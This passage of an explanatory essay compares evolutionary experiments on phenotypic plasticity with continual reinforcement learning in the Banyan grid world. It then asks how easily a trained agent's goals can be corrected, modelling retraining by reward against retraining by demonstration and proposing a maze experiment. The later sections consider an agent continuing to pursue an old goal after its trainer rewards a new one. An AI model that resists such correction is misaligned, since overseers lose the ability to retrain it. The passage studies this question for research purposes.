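where $G$ is the genetic variance in the intercept and $\gamma$ the strength of selection. Let $B = 1$, $G\gamma = 0.1$ and $E = 2$. In an inflexible population, with $b = 0$, the intercept moves by 0.2. In a flexible one with $b = 0.9$, it moves by only 0.02, because individuals have already made most of the adjustment themselves.

In *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity Stabilizes Evolution in Fluctuating Environments*, Lalejini, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) also used Avida to test this shielding effect. In two treatments, the programs' environment alternated every 15 to 20 generations between two states with opposite rewards. In the first, the programs could sense which tasks were currently rewarded, and the researchers started the main experiment with programs that already switched perfectly. In the second, the sensors didn't work. In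 a third treatment, the environment stayed constant.

Programs without sensors accumulated many more mutations, and new variants took over their populations more often. Flexible programs evolved much more like programs in the constant environment, even though their environment changed as often as it did for the programs without sensors.

The researchers then added 71 tasks that earned a reward in every environment. Lineages without sensors discovered more of these tasks but kept fewer. In 97% of these losses, the same mutation, or another in the same generation, also changed which of the original tasks the program performed.

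The size of the rewards explains why. Performing a punished task halved a program's speed, so a mutation that removed the task doubled it. Each additional task increased speed by only 10%. If these bonuses multiply, a mutation that removes one punished task can destroy seven additional tasks and still leave the program slightly faster, since $2/1.1^7 \approx 1.03$. Flexible programs avoided this damage because they rarely needed such mutations.

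Kumawat's and Lalejini's experiments therefore support different conclusions partly because only Lalejini's flexible programs had sensors. Similarly, if something in a trained agent's context, such as an instruction, reliably shows which goal applies, the agent can switch goals without any change to its weights. Otherwise, training has to change the weights each time the goal changes, and may damage unrelated abilities.

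Shielding protects a population from changes that its existing response already handles, but not from a change in what the cue means, and this limit matters for correcting an agent. If the best trait in the example became $-E$, the inflexible population would be 2 units from the new optimum and the flexible one would be 3.8 units away. Lalejini and colleagues didn't test such a change, because their cues were always accurate and the same two environments kept returning.

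### Where the population starts

Most earlier simulations used a single pair of environments, but Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) used 105 pairs in *The variability of evolvability*. Each simulated organism had a gene network that turned a starting row of cells into a two-dimensional pattern. The target pattern alternated between two possibilities, each with its own starting row.

Alternating targets helped some populations reach a higher maximum fitness than they did with a constant target, but prevented others from doing so. Alternation usually raised average fitness. In the 15 pairs the researchers studied most closely, it also made organisms more robust to mutation.

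The best explanation found for the differences was where the population had ended up by the time the target changed. In the pair where alternation helped most, many mutations to the best network improved its fit to the next target, but in the pair where it did most harm, almost no mutation affected that fit, so selection had few differences to act on. Across 13 of the 15 pairs, excluding two outliers, the variation in mutants' fitness on the next target explained about half of the differences in alternation's effect.

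Both biological predictions held in this one set of simulations. For two pairs of targets, the networks evolved to use the starting row as a cue and could produce either pattern without mutation. Some also produced the right pattern from starting rows that were new to them. Over time, the proportion of their mutations that helped after a switch fell. For two other pairs, the networks suited only one target at a time, but the proportion of helpful mutations rose. The starting row was available as a cue in all four pairs, so a reliable cue doesn't guarantee that networks will evolve to use it.

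Nick Cheney, one of the researchers, told the University of Vermont that these ideas resemble a growing area of AI research on systems that learn continually.

### Agents that keep training as their tasks change

Most of the agents described so far finished training before they were tested. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed the tasks repeatedly during training. They built a grid world called Banyan, where an agent has to make a goal object by combining and transforming other objects. The agent sees which object to make but not the recipe.

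The researchers could vary three properties of the tasks separately:

- The *layout* is the arrangement of the walls, like the floor plan of a kitchen.
- The *object assignment* determines which objects the recipe uses, like its ingredients.
- The *topology* is the structure of the recipe, meaning how many steps it has and which depend on which.

To measure what happens when one collection of tasks replaces another, they defined the transfer gap

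$$\Delta_i = S_{\text{start}}(d_i) - S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1}),$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$th collection and $S$ is the agent's success rate. An agent that finishes the first collection at 0.8 and starts the second at 0.6 has a gap of −0.2.

When the collection changed only once, more variety of any of the three kinds brought the gap closer to zero. Agents trained on more recipe structures (more varied topology) also did better on the first collection after training on the second. This is probably because a policy that has learned one structure can reuse its order of steps in a new room or with new objects, but a new structure requires a new order.

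The researchers then trained agents on ten collections in a row, with 100 million steps on each. They varied layouts and topologies together.

| Layouts and topologies (number of each) | Combinations per collection | Success at the end of the tenth collection |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 0.81 |

With 16 of each, agents kept getting better at learning new collections, and their final success rate rose from 0.69 on the first collection to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, they started every new collection at about the level they had reached on the previous one, but then barely improved. Their final success rate was 0.79 on the third collection and 0.81 on the tenth.

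A transfer gap near zero is therefore weaker evidence of adaptability than it seems. An agent that stays at 0.8 through a change and doesn't improve afterwards also has no gap.

Lack of practice may explain part of the plateau. If 100 million steps are spread evenly, each of 256 combinations gets about 390,000 steps, but each of 65,536 gets only about 1,500. Lack of practice can't easily explain why, in the most varied condition, success on the first collection rose from 0.77 to 0.93 while the agent trained only on the other nine. The agent ended up better at tasks it had last practised nine collections earlier than at those it had just practised. Seth and colleagues suspect that the features an agent learns first shape everything it learns later, but they haven't tested this.

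The plateau also appeared in larger networks, in a transformer, and in a physics game with a different kind of task. Most of these experiments used only three training runs per condition.

### Why did the agents stop improving?

The shielding effect has a close parallel in training. The algorithm used for the ten collections strengthens an action according to how much better the result was than the agent had predicted. If the agent always succeeds and expects to, it gets no signal to change its weights. But the agents in the most varied condition still failed about a fifth of the time, so they had plenty of errors to learn from.

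The network may also become harder to train. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024 how this can happen gradually when a network trains on one task after another. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the network's least useful units with new ones.

Seth and colleagues tried this remedy, extra practice on earlier collections, and a separate output layer for each collection. None of the three restored improvement in the most varied condition. The agents kept improving at old tasks, so they had not lost the ability to learn altogether. The researchers conclude that training continued to refine what the collections had in common but failed to fit the details of each new one. Combinations of the remedies, or much larger networks, might still work.

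### From skills to goals

Banyan measures skill, because the agent was always rewarded for making the object it was shown, and that objective could stay the same while the recipes changed. The agent's plateau shows that it failed to master new recipes, but is little evidence of whether it would keep pursuing an old goal after the trainer started rewarding a different one. OpenAI's finding that a model trained on beneficial traits was harder to push towards harm is closer to the question, but the experiment didn't compare training on few goals with training on many.

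The answer may also depend on how the trainer tries to change the goal. Suppose an agent pursues the new goal with probability $p$ and the old one otherwise, and a single adjustable number controls this choice. If the trainer rewards only the new goal, the agent learns only from episodes in which it happens to try it. With small updates of size $\eta$, the average amount of training needed to raise $p$ from $p_0$ to one half is

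$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

If the trainer instead supplies demonstrations of the new goal, and the agent learns to imitate them, the amount is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[2 - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

| Initial chance of pursuing the new goal | Training by reward | Training by demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3.1 |
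| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |

The table gives the amounts in units of $1/\eta$. An agent that almost never tries the new goal is like Petak's populations when nearly every mutation left their fitness unchanged. If varied training leaves an agent sometimes trying other goals, it could therefore make the agent much easier to retrain by reward, but it would make less difference if the trainer used demonstrations.

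An experiment on goals could use the mazes with cheese and a dish. One group of agents would always be rewarded for choosing the cheese. A second group's reward would alternate between the cheese and the dish in long blocks, with no cue to show which one was rewarded. A third group's reward would vary between them from episode to episode, and a coloured light would show which one was rewarded. All three groups would train in the same mazes for the same time. The researchers would then reward a new object, a bell, and count the updates each group needed before it usually chose the bell when all three objects were present.

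They would also need to measure how quickly each group learned an unfamiliar kind of maze while its reward stayed the same. A group that was slow to learn both the bell and the new maze would probably have lost trainability. If a group learned the new maze quickly but the bell slowly, its existing goal would be the more likely obstacle, especially if demonstrations also worked slowly. Repeating the experiment with more goals, and separately with more mazes, would show which kind of variety was responsible.

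The biological results suggest that the second group should return quickly to the cheese or the dish but have no advantage with the bell. The third group should switch between the cheese and the dish without retraining, but it would have the most to unlearn if the researchers reversed the meaning of the light.
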